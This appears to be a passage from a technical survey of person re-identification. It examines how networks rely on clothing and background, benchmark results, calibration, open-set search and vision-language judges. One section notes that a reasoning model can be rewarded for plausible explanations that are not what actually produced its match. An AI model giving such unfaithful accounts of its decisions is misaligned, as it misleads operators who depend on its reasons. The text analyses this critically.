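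### Tests with changed or recoloured clothes

Removing colour from every picture is an artificial test, because a camera network's images change from colour to grey between training and use only if it also records at night. In 2020, several groups published tests in which people had changed their clothes.

In the video-game dataset VC-Clothes, every character wears the same outfit in front of the second and third cameras, and can wear another in front of the fourth. When Wan and colleagues compared the two camera pairs, the neural network PCB had a rank-1 accuracy of 94.7 per cent with the same clothes and 62.0 per cent with changed ones. They reported a relative loss of about 30 to 50 per cent for neural networks, and the four networks lost between 24.5 and 42.9 percentage points. Two systems with hand-designed features each lost more than 50 points.

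The camera pair changed along with the clothes, so part of the loss may come from a harder scene or angle. Wan and colleagues acknowledge this but consider clothing the main cause. They also matched the training images to each condition, so the networks in the changed-clothes test had apparently trained on people who changed clothes. The networks' errors may therefore reflect the difficulty of recognising people without clothing cues, as well as a shortcut learned from unchanging outfits.

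In another test, the gallery images came from the third and fourth cameras. PCB scored 72.3 per cent on queries from the second camera, where characters wore an outfit that also appeared in the gallery, and 53.9 per cent on queries from the first, where they wore a new outfit. The two conditions again differed in query camera as well as outfit.

The LTCC dataset can be used to compare one trained network's accuracy on two tests that use the same cameras. Qian and colleagues collected its 17,138 images of 152 people from 12 cameras in an office building over two months. Of these people, 91 changed clothes, wearing about five outfits each on average. In the standard test, any image of the person from another camera counts as a correct match, even if the clothes are the same. In the clothes-changing test, only images in different clothes count. ResNet-50's rank-1 accuracy was 58.8 per cent on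 the standard test and 20.1 per cent on the clothes-changing test.

The difference of almost 39 points also reflects factors other than reliance on clothing. A query has fewer correct answers in the clothes-changing test, which makes a correct first result less likely whatever the network relies on. Images in other clothes may also come from another day, with other lighting. But ResNet-50's mAP on the standard test was only 26.0, which is very low for a network with its rank-1 accuracy. This would make sense if the network usually found an image of the person in the same outfit and ranked most of the person's other images low.

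Training on people who change clothes does not necessarily teach a network to ignore clothing. When Qian and colleagues trained ResNet-50 only on the 46 people in the LTCC training set with several outfits, its score on the clothes-changing test rose by just 0.6 points. They note that people often keep part of an outfit, such as their shoes, so clothing remains useful evidence. Identity classification also does little to discourage the use of clothing. If Ana has five outfits that nobody else in the training set wears, a network can lower its loss by learning to associate all five with her.

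Div-Market is a test set that changes the colour or texture of people's clothes but not the type of garment. The team that made it, which also proposed CASE-Net, used a generative model to alter the clothes of 200 people from Market-1501, producing 24,732 test images. Different people can have the same new clothes, so the possible matches for a query can include other people in the same colour and the right person in a different one. The same six standard networks, trained on ordinary Market-1501 photographs, scored between 9.2 and 19.7 per cent rank-1, compared with between 79.5 and 94.4 per cent on the original test.

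The two ranges are not directly comparable, because the edited test has a different gallery and its images may contain traces of the generator. Generated images with the original colours would have been a useful control. CASE-Net reached 56.2 per cent on the edited images, so many of them contained enough evidence to find the right person. But its mAP was only 13.5, so it usually missed most of the other correct images. CASE-Net also learns to generate images during training, which may have helped it match the edited ones. This can't be the whole explanation, though, because DG-Net also trains with an image generator and scored 19.7 per cent.

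### Colour, texture and garment shape

A change of clothes, such as from a red woollen coat to a blue raincoat, can alter colour, texture and outline together. PRCC separates these cues best, because Yang and colleagues tested the same networks on colour photographs and on contour sketches. An edge detector produced the sketches, which keep the main lines of the body and clothes but remove colour and most texture.

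PRCC contains 33,698 images of 221 people from three cameras. Each person wears the same clothes in front of cameras A and B, which are in different rooms, and different clothes in front of camera C on another day. The gallery has one picture from camera A of each of the 71 test people, so random guessing would give a rank-1 accuracy of about 1.4 per cent. The table shows rank-1 accuracy for four networks.

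| Network | Same clothes, colour | Same clothes, sketch | Changed clothes, colour | Changed clothes, sketch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 74.80% | 37.25% | 19.43% | 18.39% |
| VGG16 | 71.39% | 54.00% | 18.21% | 18.79% |
| HA-CNN | 82.45% | 58.63% | 21.81% | 20.45% |
| PCB | 86.88% | 57.36% | 22.86% | 22.48% |

Colour and texture gave photographs an advantage of 17 to 38 points over sketches when people wore the same clothes, but almost none when they changed. Colour and texture therefore accounted for much of the success on unchanged clothes and barely helped to find someone in a new outfit.

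Colour may even have made matching worse. When people changed clothes, VGG16 ranked the right person in the top 20 of 71 for 81.27 per cent of the sketches but only 60.76 per cent of the colour photographs. ResNet-50 and HA-CNN also did better with sketches on this measure, while PCB did slightly worse. A sketch contains no evidence about the person that the photograph lacks, so the extra failures with photographs suggest that the colour of the new clothes lowered the right person's rank.

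The effect of garment shape is harder to isolate. PCB's score on sketches fell from 57.36 to 22.48 per cent when clothes changed, even though the sketches had no colour. Some of this loss presumably comes from a different hem, collar or cut. But the pictures from camera C were also taken on another day, and everyone had changed clothes by then, so PRCC can't show how much the new session alone would have lowered the score.

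Yang and colleagues also grouped 59 of the test people by what they had changed. Using colour photographs, PCB scored 24.47 per cent for the 23 people who had changed only their upper-body clothes and 20.14 per cent for the 24 who had changed both upper- and lower-body clothes. It scored 9.58 per cent for the 12 who had also changed items such as shoes, bags, hats or haircut. This last score is consistent with the suspicion that hair and bags can serve as shortcuts, but it is based on only 12 people, and the three groups may differ in other ways.

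For the 23 people who had changed only their upper-body clothes, PCB scored 2.02 per cent using only the upper body, roughly the same as guessing. It scored 27.24 per cent using only the lower body, slightly more than with the whole picture. Nearly all of the useful evidence apparently came from the unchanged trousers or skirt. If the upper-body images included the head, as seems likely, the network gained almost nothing from the face or hair.

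None of these experiments isolates texture. Grey images keep texture but lose colour, sketches lose both, and the edits in Div-Market can change both. Subtracting the performance drop on grey images from the drop on sketches would not isolate texture's effect either, because the grey tests used Market-1501 and the sketches used PRCC, so the result would also reflect differences between the datasets.

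More recent work indicates that networks can rely on clothing even when an image has no colour. Xu, Wang and Niu (2026), in *CMCC-ReID*, examined CAL, a 2022 method that trains a network to suppress clothing cues. In their example, CAL's heat map shows little response to the clothes in a colour photograph but centres on them in an infrared picture. They argue that the low contrast of infrared images makes it harder to separate clothes from the body. They also report that a system designed to match infrared and colour pictures did worse than a plain ResNet-50 when people also changed clothes. Heat maps of a single person are weak evidence, but the result is consistent with the drop on PRCC sketches.

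Matching people without colour is also possible but more difficult. *MINER* reports the results of a 2026 competition in which cameras filmed people from above, with their faces hidden and their clothes unchanged. In the colour track, the average entry had a rank-1 accuracy of 85.7 per cent and the winner 100 per cent. In the depth track, where images record only distance from the camera, the average was 47.1 per cent and the winner reached 98.8 per cent. Depth images include the shape of clothes and hair, so the depth scores do not reflect body shape alone.

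### Scores in 2025 and 2026

*MINER* (2026) reports seven methods with 100.0 per cent rank-1 accuracy on PRCC when people wear the same clothes. When the clothes change, the same seven score between 55.2 and 74.5 per cent, so even the best method ranks the wrong person first on about a quarter of queries.

These methods were all designed to handle changes of clothing, but ordinary re-identification training still produces networks that fail when clothes change. *MINER* retrained CLIP-ReID, a 2023 method for people whose clothes stay the same, and it scored 17.5 per cent on PRCC and 17.3 per cent on LTCC. CLIP-ReID starts from the large pretrained network CLIP, yet its PRCC score is slightly lower than ResNet-50's in 2020.

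Scores for different methods are often hard to compare because the networks differ in size and pretraining. The next table therefore includes only methods that use the same large pretrained network, EVA-CLIP. CSCI is designed to separate colour from identity, and DIFFER uses text descriptions to separate clothing and pose from lasting traits. The first row shows EVA-CLIP trained to classify identity, with no special treatment of clothing. All scores are for matching people who have changed clothes.

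| Method | PRCC, rank-1 | PRCC, mAP | LTCC, rank-1 | LTCC, mAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity classification only | 65.1% | 63.0 | 54.6% | 30.4 |
| MADE (2024) | 64.3% | 59.1 | 47.4% | 24.4 |
| CSCI (2025) | 66.2% | 61.3 | 47.8% | 24.4 |
| DIFFER (2025) | 68.5% | 64.7 | 58.2% | 31.6 |
| ORTHO (2026) | 74.4% | 70.2 | 56.1% | 30.2 |
| MINER, starting from EVA-CLIP | 74.5% | 70.0 | 60.2% | 34.4 |
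| MINER, starting from DIFFER | 73.9% | 69.7 | 60.9% | 33.3 |

Plain identity training does better than MADE on both datasets, and better than CSCI on LTCC by almost 7 points. Much of the progress since 2020 may therefore come from better pretrained networks. The scores come from different research groups, whose settings may differ, so the comparison is not exact. Pretraining can't explain all of the progress, because HPL, a 2025 method built on the much smaller ResNet-50, has a rank-1 accuracy of 74.3 per cent on PRCC, about the same as MINER. The comparison does not include an LTCC score for HPL.

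A method that leads on one benchmark often loses that lead on the other. ORTHO's rank-1 accuracy is 5.9 points higher than DIFFER's on PRCC but 2.1 points lower on LTCC. The contrast is sharper for CCAF, an earlier method with a different pretrained network. It beats DIFFER on PRCC with 70.4 per cent, but its 42.9 per cent on LTCC is 15.3 points below DIFFER's score. The datasets pose different problems, since PRCC has three cameras and one change of clothes per person, whereas LTCC has 12 cameras, between two and 14 outfits for each person who changes, and lighting that varies from day to night.

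The test sets are also small. If each person contributes the same number of queries, each of the 71 test people in PRCC accounts for 1.4 points of rank-1, and each of the 45 in LTCC who change clothes accounts for 2.2. The difference between DIFFER and ORTHO on LTCC could therefore come from a single person. MINER's 0.1-point lead over ORTHO on PRCC is too small to show that MINER is better, and ORTHO is 0.2 points ahead in mAP.

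MINER fine-tunes a finished network by controlling which pictures appear together in training. It chooses two cameras and one person at random, then tends to choose other people whose average embeddings are similar to that person's. For each person chosen, it takes pictures in two different outfits, one from each camera, and favours outfits whose average embeddings are far apart. The probability of choosing outfits *a* and *b* is

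$$\pi(a,b)=\frac{e^{-s(a,b)}}{\sum_{a',b'}e^{-s(a',b')}}$$

where *s* is the cosine similarity of the two average embeddings and the sum covers all permitted pairs of outfits. For example, if a person has two permitted pairs with similarities of 0.9 and 0.3, the less similar pair has a probability of about 65 per cent. The loss then pulls together all the pictures of one person and pushes away the lookalikes. Under these conditions, matching coats is a poor way to lower the loss.

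The researchers tested the two kinds of selection separately, averaging rank-1 accuracy on PRCC over three runs. Choosing both people and outfits at random gave 67.1 per cent. Choosing dissimilar outfits raised this to 67.5, choosing similar people raised it to 72.0, and doing both raised it to 73.6. Most of the gain on PRCC therefore came from training the network to tell similar-looking people apart. Making the clothing changes more extreme added little because each person in the training set has only two outfits, which leaves almost nothing to choose between. On Celeb-ReID-light, a collection of celebrity photographs with more varied clothes, choosing dissimilar outfits added 1.7 points and choosing similar people added 1.0.

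MINER improved every network it was applied to, raising rank-1 accuracy by an average of 6.7 points over three datasets. However, which starting network gives the better result depends on the benchmark. On the clothes-changing collection DeepChange, MINER scored 66.8 per cent when it started from EVA-CLIP and 57.8 per cent when it started from DIFFER. On VC-Clothes, it scored 81.3 per cent from EVA-CLIP and 88.8 per cent from DIFFER. The method also needs a label for each outfit and at least two outfits per person, which ordinary surveillance collections don't supply.

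Researchers disagree about whether suppressing clothing cues harms searches in which people wear the same clothes. Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) say in *Two-Stage Prompt Learning* that it often does, and propose a single network that can keep or suppress clothing information according to an instruction. They report an improvement of up to 9.2 per cent in mAP for same-clothes matching on LTCC. The *MINER* results show no such harm. On LTCC's standard test, MINER had a rank-1 accuracy of 93.8 per cent, compared with 85.0 for DIFFER and 73.8 for TransReID, which does not try to suppress clothing. But the standard test also includes pictures of people in changed clothes, so gains from recognising people across outfits may hide a loss on unchanged ones. PRCC's same-clothes test excludes changed outfits, but seven methods score 100 per cent on it, so it is too easy to reveal a small loss.

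## Confident false matches

A false match at the top of the list would do less harm if the system gave it a low score, because the operator could then treat it with suspicion. But when a network relies heavily on background and clothing, a stranger in a similar coat in front of the same wall can score higher than many correct matches. Consistent with this, Qi and colleagues observed that most of the top false matches had colours like the query's.

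### Three meanings of confidence

A match called "confident" may have a high similarity score, a large lead over the next candidate, or a high probability of being correct. In the invented search for the woman in the red coat, the stranger scored 0.96 and led the next candidate by 0.16, but neither number is a probability.

A high similarity score is strong evidence of a match only if photographs of different people usually score much lower. *In PRAISE of Attributes* contains an extreme case where they did not. The researchers scored each photograph against a list of short descriptions, such as a person wearing a red shirt, and then measured how similar two photographs' scores were across the whole list. On Market-1501, pairs came out near the top of the scale whether or not they showed the same person, so a high similarity score was weak evidence of a match.

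The gap has a different weakness, because it only compares candidates with one another. Software often converts the scores into shares that add up to one, using the formula that gives identity classification its probabilities. Adding the same amount to every score leaves these shares unchanged. With the formula's constant τ set to 0.1, two candidates scoring 0.90 and 0.70 receive 88 and 12 per cent. Two candidates scoring 0.30 and 0.10 receive the same shares, although both may be the wrong person. *From Calibration to Refinement* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) attributes overconfidence to the same property in a related setting, where some training photographs carry the wrong person's label.

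### How a shared coat raises a stranger's score

Suppose a system's similarity score is 0.4 times the agreement in identity cues plus 0.6 times the agreement in context cues. Cosine similarity gives this sum when one part of the embedding encodes identity, another encodes context, and they make up 40 and 60 per cent of its squared length. Real embeddings don't separate identity from context this cleanly, but the example shows how the weights affect a search. The query is again the woman in the red coat by the wall.

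| Gallery image | Identity agreement | Context agreement | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| The woman, same coat, same place | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.86 |
| Stranger, similar coat, same place | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.58 |
| The woman, new clothes, elsewhere | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.38 |
| Another stranger, elsewhere | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.10 |

If the gallery contains the woman only in new clothes, the stranger in the similar coat ranks first, with 0.58 against 0.38. To see how much the weighting matters, let *w* be the weight on context and 1 − *w* the weight on identity:

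$$s_{\text{woman}}=0.8(1-w)+0.1w=0.8-0.7w$$

$$s_{\text{stranger}}=0.1(1-w)+0.9w=0.1+0.8w$$

The two scores are equal when *w* = 0.7/1.5, or about 0.47. Below that, the woman ranks first. At a context weight of 0.4, for example, she scores 0.52 and the stranger 0.42. The system can therefore give context some weight and still rank her first, but the limit is lower if the stranger resembles her. If the stranger's identity agreement were 0.5 instead of 0.1, the context weight would have to fall below about 0.27.

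With the original weights, no cut-off both accepts the woman in her new clothes and rejects the stranger. A cut-off of 0.5 accepts only the stranger, 0.3 accepts both, and 0.6 rejects both. A cut-off of 0.6 would still accept the woman in her red coat, so it would look like a good choice in a test where nobody changes clothes.

The gap between the top two scores is no better as a warning. The stranger scores 0.20 higher than the woman. If she is not in the gallery, the next candidate is the other stranger at 0.10, and the gap grows to 0.48. The false match then looks more convincing, even though the gallery contains no correct match.

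### Calibrating a match score

Face verification is the task of deciding whether two pictures of faces show the same person. Salvador, Cairns and colleagues (2021), in *FairCal*, call a model for this task calibrated if

$$P(Y=1\mid \hat{C}=c)=c$$

Here *Y* is 1 when the two pictures show the same person, and $\hat{C}$ is the model's confidence. Calibration requires that 80 per cent of the pairs given a confidence of 0.8 are true matches. Engineers can calibrate a finished system by using pairs with known answers to fit a curve that converts cosine similarity into a probability.

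Calibration with a single curve converts similarity scores to probabilities without changing their ranking, because the curve always rises. If a stranger's score of 0.58 becomes 70 per cent, the correct match's score of 0.38 becomes something lower, and the stranger still ranks first. Calibration can give a false match a more realistic probability, but it can't replace the false match with the right one.

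The definition also refers to pairs drawn from a particular population, and a curve fitted to one population can mislead in another. Suppose a cut-off accepts 90 per cent of true pairs and 1 per cent of pairs of strangers. If half the pairs in a test are true, about 99 per cent of the accepted ones are correct. In a search where only one pair in a thousand is true, the same cut-off gives

$$\frac{0.001\times0.9}{0.001\times0.9+0.999\times0.01}\approx 0.08$$

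so about 92 per cent of the accepted pairs are false. The system and the cut-off are the same in both cases, and only the share of true pairs has changed.

A confidence score that is right on average can also be wrong for particular kinds of pair. Suppose 1,000 pairs have the same similarity score. In 800 of them, the two pictures come from different places, and 95 per cent are true matches, because a pair without a shared background needs strong agreement in identity cues to reach that score. The other 200 show similar coats in the same place, and only 30 per cent are true matches. Overall, 820 of the 1,000 are true matches, so a calibrated system gives every pair a confidence of 82 per cent. This is far too high for the 200 pairs with similar coats and the same background, which are the most likely to mislead an operator.

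Salvador and colleagues faced the same problem with ethnic groups, and therefore ask for calibration to hold within each group. At an ordinary cut-off that accepted 5 per cent of all pairs of different people, Black people were 15 times as likely as white people to be falsely matched. A single calibration curve did not reduce the imbalance. Their method sorts the face embeddings into clusters, without using demographic labels, and fits a separate curve for each cluster. This reduced the ratio to 1.2, compared with 1.7 for the best earlier method that left the network unchanged.

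Engineers could in principle do the same for context, with one curve for pairs from the same camera and another for pairs from different cameras. Separate curves can change the ranking, since a score of 0.58 for two pictures from the same camera might then correspond to a lower probability than a score of 0.38 for two pictures from different cameras. But Salvador and colleagues worked with faces, so their results don't show how well this would work for clothing and backgrounds. Engineers would also need to refit the curves whenever the scores changed, for example after camera-specific normalisation.

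### The effect of gallery size

Each additional stranger in the gallery is another chance of a false match. Suppose any one stranger has a 0.1 per cent chance of scoring higher than the right person. If the gallery contains *N* strangers and their chances are independent, the probability that at least one of them does so is

$$1-(1-0.001)^N$$

If a system wrongly matches 0.1 per cent of pairs of strangers, and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false match is 9.5 per cent when it compares a person with 100 strangers, 63 per cent with 1,000, and more than 99.99 per cent with 10,000. A system that seems almost perfect when it compares two people at a time can therefore fail in most searches of a large gallery.

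Shared context breaks the independence assumption. Suppose one query in ten shows a person who has since changed clothes, and each stranger has a 1 per cent chance of outscoring the right person on those queries and no chance on the rest. The average is still 0.1 per cent per stranger. With 1,000 strangers, nearly every search for someone in new clothes fails and all the others succeed, so the overall failure rate is about 10 per cent instead of 63. An operator who knew only the average would not know that all the failures involve people who had changed clothes.

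The risk of a false match depends on who the strangers in the gallery are, as well as how many there are. In a search for someone in a red winter coat, a thousand people photographed in another city in summer may add less risk than ten people who walked past the same wall on the same cold morning. A larger gallery from the same site is more likely to include such people.

### When the person is not in the gallery

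A search returns a top result even when the person is absent, so an operator needs to know when to distrust that result. Dou, Wang and colleagues (2022) noted in *Reliability-Aware Prediction via Uncertainty Learning for Person Image Retrieval* that existing systems rarely indicated whether a result was reliable. The usual benchmarks do not expose this problem because they are closed-set tests, in which every scored query has at least one correct image in the gallery.

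An open-set test also includes queries for people who are not in the gallery, and lets the system report no match. The simplest way to do this is to report a match only if the top score exceeds a chosen threshold. Testers then need two error rates. The false-alarm rate is the share of absent people for whom the system reports a match anyway. The miss rate is the share of people in the gallery whom it fails to identify, because their score is too low or someone else's is higher. A stricter threshold lowers the false-alarm rate but raises the miss rate, so a miss rate is only informative alongside the false-alarm rate at the same threshold.

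Engineers often set the threshold on pairs of images, as Salvador and colleagues did with their target of accepting 5 per cent of stranger pairs. In a search, that rate applies to every stranger. With 20 independent strangers, this threshold gives a false alarm in 64 per cent of searches for an absent person. To keep false alarms to 1 per cent of searches among 1,000 strangers, the threshold can accept only about one stranger pair in 100,000. A threshold that strict would probably also reject the woman in her new clothes.

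Dou and colleagues proposed rejecting unreliable queries before looking at the results. Their network estimates how ambiguous an image is, as a variance σ², and learns to do so through the loss

$$L_d\approx\frac{1}{\sigma^2}L+\log\sigma^2$$

where *L* is the ordinary identity classification loss. A large variance reduces the first term but increases the second, so it lowers the total only for images that are hard to classify. For a fixed *L*, the total is lowest when σ² equals *L*. Images with a large variance also have less influence on training.

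The network also measures how uncertain its embedding is by processing the query several times, each time with some connections randomly switched off, and calculating how far the resulting embeddings spread. The system accepts the query only if both kinds of uncertainty are below limits that the operator can set according to how serious an error would be.

This should help with blurred or partly hidden people, but both estimates depend only on the query image, so they don't change if the person is missing from the gallery or if a stranger there wears the same coat. Given a sharp, well-lit photograph of the woman by the wall, the system would probably pass it on both checks and still return the stranger.

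### Distance and entropy as warning signs

*In PRAISE of Attributes* compares two possible warning signs of a wrong match. It plots a trained network's error rate against the cosine distance between the query and its top match, which is one minus their similarity, and against entropy, which here measures how evenly the network spreads its probability over the possible answers. The queries are photographs from Market-1501 and written descriptions from another collection, RSTPReID.

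The error rate rose fairly smoothly with the distance between the query and its top match. Entropy was a less reliable guide to errors because its curve was noisy, and in some ranges the error rate was high even though entropy was low.

The paper's explanation is that methods usually calculate entropy from a classifier whose classes are the training people. Suppose three training people are the only classes, and the network assigns a new passer-by probabilities of 98, 1 and 1 per cent. The entropy is then

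$$-\sum_i p_i\log p_i\approx 0.11$$

compared with a maximum of about 1.10 for three equal probabilities. The low value shows only that the passer-by resembles one training person much more than the other two. The resemblance may come from a coat, and it does not show that the right gallery image is nearby.

Experiments in the same paper show that pushing a network towards confident answers can make it less accurate. TENT, a 2021 method, adjusts a network during use to reduce the entropy of its outputs. Applied to PLIP, a network pretrained on captioned pictures of people, it lowered rank-1 accuracy from 62.6 to 52.7 per cent on Market-1501 and from 34.2 to 29.8 per cent on MSMT17.

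PRAISE, the paper's proposed method, also adjusts the network during use, but it moves the query closer to a group of top candidates instead of only one. It reached 71.1 per cent on Market-1501. A version that used only the current top match reached 58.2 per cent, below the network with no adjustment, although its mAP was higher. If the top match is wrong, each adjustment moves the query closer to the wrong person.

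It is less clear whether distance would remain a useful warning when context changes. People in Market-1501 keep the same clothes, so its curve can't be used to test this. In the example with the weights of 0.4 and 0.6, the woman in her old coat is at a distance of 0.14 from the query and the stranger is at 0.42, so the closer match is correct. In her new clothes, she is at 0.62, farther away than the stranger. A false match to the stranger would therefore have a smaller distance than a correct match to the woman in new clothes from a gallery without the stranger.

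The paper offers a proof that error cannot fall as distance grows, but the proof uses the distance from the query to its correct match. An operator who does not know the correct match can measure only the distance to the top result. When a stranger ranks first, the correct match is far away, as the proof would suggest, but the operator sees the shorter distance to the stranger.

The proof also assumes that the query is equally likely to be displaced from its correct match in any direction. A new coat violates this assumption if the network encodes colour, because the embedding moves towards those of other people in coats of that colour. Song and colleagues likewise found that a change of camera moves different people's embeddings in partly the same direction. In both cases, a stranger's embedding is especially likely to lie near the query.

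Match distance may still help identify errors when people change clothes. If the change increases the distance to the correct person and nobody else in the gallery is wearing the old outfit, the top match will tend to be both wrong and distant, so a distance threshold will reject it. The threshold fails when someone else is wearing that outfit, because the wrong person can then match at a short distance. A convincing test would plot error against distance separately for changed and unchanged clothes, and for galleries with and without strangers in similar outfits.

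### Agreement between two models

If two models trained in different ways match an image to the same person, their agreement may be a better sign that the match is correct than either model's score. Dominguez-Dager and colleagues tested this on CHIRLA, a dataset that some of them had helped create. Seven cameras recorded 22 people in an office over seven months, and the people changed clothes between sessions. Two of the four test scenarios stay within one session, and the other two, which the researchers call long-term, span different days.

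The system uses two specialised networks, DIFFER and SapiensID, neither of which was trained on CHIRLA. SapiensID recognises both faces and bodies. When the two networks' top results show the same person, the system keeps SapiensID's ranking. Otherwise, it combines the top eight images from each network, removes duplicates and passes them to a judge, Qwen3.6-27B. This general vision-language model, which has no special training for re-identification, receives the query and the candidates together and ranks the candidates.

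The table gives the results in per cent. "Averaged scores" puts the two networks' similarity scores on the same scale and averages them. "Perfect choice" is the rank-1 accuracy of an imaginary system that always picks a correct network when at least one is correct.

| Scenario | Networks agree | Correct when they agree | SapiensID, rank-1 | Averaged scores, rank-1 | With judge, rank-1 | Perfect choice, rank-1 |
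|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term | 25.4 | 64.2 | 35.5 | 41.0 | 46.9 | 50.1 |
| Long-term, several cameras | 34.8 | 70.9 | 43.4 | 48.6 | 57.0 | 61.8 |
| One session, several cameras | 45.1 | 85.5 | 61.3 | 64.5 | 76.1 | 74.7 |
| One session, reappearance | 53.0 | 79.1 | 65.5 | 65.9 | 77.4 | 75.5 |
| Average | 39.6 | 74.9 | 51.4 | 55.0 | 64.4 | 65.5 |

Agreement between the two networks was informative in every scenario. In the long-term scenario, SapiensID alone was right for 35.5 per cent of queries, but when both networks gave the same answer, it was right 64.2 per cent of the time. Across days, the networks agreed less often than within a session, and their agreed answers were less reliable. An operator who learned during one session that about four in five agreed answers were correct would trust them too much months later.

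Cases in which both networks choose the same wrong person never reach the judge. They make up about 6.5 to 11 per cent of all queries, depending on the scenario, calculated by multiplying how often the networks agree by how often the shared answer is wrong. Two networks trained on different pictures can still both match people by similar coats, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. The experiment does not show how many of the shared errors came from clothing.

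Even so, the judge helped in all four scenarios, raising average rank-1 accuracy from 51.4 to 64.4 per cent, compared with 55.0 per cent for averaged scores. Within a session, it did slightly better than a perfect choice between the two networks' top results, which is possible because it could also promote a candidate that neither network had ranked first. Across days, when clothes had changed, it fell short of that perfect choice by 3.2 and 4.8 points.

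Using the judge only when the networks disagreed reduced calls to it by 40 per cent. Rank-1 accuracy did not change significantly, but mAP fell by 1.8 to 3.8 points, depending on the size of the candidate pool, because the system left SapiensID's lists unchanged below the top result.

The evidence comes from very few people. Only 10 of the 22 people appear as queries in the long-term scenario, and 11 in the long-term scenario with several cameras. The researchers allowed for this by resampling people instead of images, which gave a 95 per cent confidence interval of 9.3 to 16.8 points for the average gain over SapiensID. They caution that intervals based on so few people can be too narrow. The galleries were also small, averaging 28 to 61 images depending on the scenario, so a pool of up to 16 candidates could cover half of a gallery. The correct person was in the pool for about 91 per cent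 of the queries on which the networks disagreed, but this share would probably be lower in a gallery of thousands.

The test was also closed-set, because the researchers left out queries for people who were missing from the gallery or served only as distractors. This removed about a quarter of the queries in the long-term scenario and almost half in the long-term scenario with several cameras. The judge's instructions require it to rank every candidate, with no option to answer that none is the right person. It returns only an order, without scores or match probabilities.

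The judge's answers also depend on the order in which it receives the images. In a test with pools of up to six candidates, swapping DIFFER's candidates with SapiensID's changed the judge's first choice for between 18 and 31 per cent of the queries it received, although overall accuracy hardly changed. This makes a single answer a weak basis for a decision about one person, even if average accuracy is good.

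The instructions tell the judge to compare build, skin tone, gender and apparent age, and not to rely mainly on clothing, although it may consider style when unsure. Removing the part about clothing lowered rank-1 accuracy by 0.6 points, which was not statistically significant. But this test used the reappearance scenario, in which people keep their clothes, so it doesn't show whether the instruction helps when they change clothes. The instruction about gender can do harm. In one example, the judge treated long hair as a female trait and moved correct candidates from ranks 2–4 to ranks 9–11.

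### Reasons given before a match

A written explanation may seem more trustworthy than a score because an operator can read it and object. In *Thinking Before Matching*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained a vision-language model to describe two photographs, compare them and then decide whether they show the same person. An ordinary retrieval network first selects the five gallery images most similar to the query. The model compares each with the query, and the system ranks those the model accepts above the rest.

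In principle the model could reject all five, which would be an open-set answer. But the reported results cover only the usual benchmarks, so they don't show how often it would do this when the person is absent.

In one example, two people wear nearly identical loose shirts and light trousers. The model describes one as an Asian woman and the other as an Asian man, and rejects the match. If the descriptions are right, the difference in sex is a good reason to reject it. Apparent sex can rule out a candidate but can't establish identity. Suppose it is the same in 96 per cent of image pairs that show one person and in 50 per cent of pairs that show two different people. A difference then divides the odds of a match by 12.5, while agreement less than doubles them. Among 1,000 strangers, about 500 would have the same apparent sex as the person in the query image.

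Apparent ethnicity has the same limitation, and in the example it matched even though the people were different. Where most passers-by belong to one group, it can't exclude many candidates either. Exclusion also depends on reading the attribute correctly. A wrong reading can exclude the right person, as the CHIRLA judge's mistake about long hair shows. If the software misreads some groups more often than others, the resulting errors will also differ between groups, as they did in Salvador and colleagues' tests.

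When the model accepts a match, its explanation often includes context cues. For a blurred image, the explanation lists a prominent bag as a strong sign that two images show the same person. For a partly blocked view, it relies on matching clothes and the overall outline. Zhang and colleagues present the model as avoiding superficial clothing matches, but in another comparison they describe clothes and a backpack as cues to identity. The bag may be good evidence if the images were taken within an hour of each other, but the explanation would be the same if someone else had picked it up.

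The training does not ensure that the stated reason is the one that produced the answer. In the final stage, the model earns a reward for using the required format. If its answer is correct, it earns a further reward for that and another that measures how well each description fits its photograph:

$$R_c=\tfrac{1}{2}\big(\mathrm{sim}(T_q,I_q)+\mathrm{sim}(T_c,I_c)\big)$$

Here $T_q$ and $T_c$ are the descriptions of the query and the candidate, $I_q$ and $I_c$ are the photographs, and a separate pretrained network computes the similarities. A model that matched people by the wall behind them while accurately describing their bags could receive the full reward, because no term in the reward measures whether the answer depends on the description.

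Two versions of the model omitted parts of the training. The first was trained on randomly chosen pairs, 99.83 per cent of which showed different people, and learned to answer "different" every time without giving any reasoning. The second was trained on harder pairs but skipped an initial stage that teaches the model to describe people, and it produced contradictory explanations. One explanation described the posture as both impossible to make out and consistent between the two pictures. This second version still had a rank-1 accuracy of 95.9 per cent on Market-1501, compared with 96.5 per cent for the full model. The similar scores may largely reflect the retrieval network that supplies the five candidates, but they show that accuracy on this benchmark reveals little about the quality of the explanations.

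The full model also has little advantage when clothes change. On PRCC, which supplied part of its training data, its rank-1 accuracy was 46.4 per cent, compared with 48.1 per cent for IRM, an earlier system without written reasoning, though its mAP was 0.2 points higher. Zhang and colleagues support their claims about reasoning mainly with selected examples, but a plausible sentence about a bag doesn't show that the bag affected the model's decision. One way to check is to edit the bag out of the photograph and see whether the model still accepts the match.

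## Testing which cue a match rests on

A network may encode whether a person is carrying a bag without using that cue to choose a match. A cue is encoded if a simple classifier can predict it from the embedding, and used if changing it changes the ranking. Only a cue the network uses can cause a false match, but encoding is easier to measure.

### Encoding and use

Suppose an embedding has three numbers. The first two are (1, 0) for Ana and (0, 1) for Bea, and the third is *t* for a red coat and −*t* for a blue one. The query shows Ana in red, while the gallery holds Ana in blue and Bea in red. Their cosine similarities to the query are

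$$s_{\text{Ana, blue}}=\frac{1-t^2}{1+t^2},\qquad s_{\text{Bea, red}}=\frac{t^2}{1+t^2}$$

With *t* = 0.1, Ana scores 0.98 and Bea 0.01, so Ana ranks first. With *t* = 1, Ana scores 0 and Bea 0.5, so Bea ranks first. The order changes at a *t* of about 0.71. A classifier that checks the sign of the third number identifies the coat colour correctly every time in both systems, although only the one with *t* = 1 confuses the women.

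A simple classifier can also miss a cue that the network uses. Suppose the third number is positive for red coats in sunlight and blue coats in shade, and negative for the other two combinations. If coat colour and light vary independently, and sun and shade are equally common, the sign does not predict coat colour. But changing only the coat colour still reverses the sign, and may change who ranks first.

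### False matches and scores by group

The easiest test is to examine the system's mistakes. An auditor collects the queries whose top result is the wrong person, counts how often that person shares the query's coat colour or camera, and compares this rate with the rate among other people drawn at random from the same gallery. The comparison is needed because some coat colours are common. If 70 of 100 false matches for people in dark coats show another dark coat, that is weak evidence that the system relies on coat colour in a winter gallery where 60 per cent of the other people wear one, but strong evidence in a gallery where 15 per cent do.

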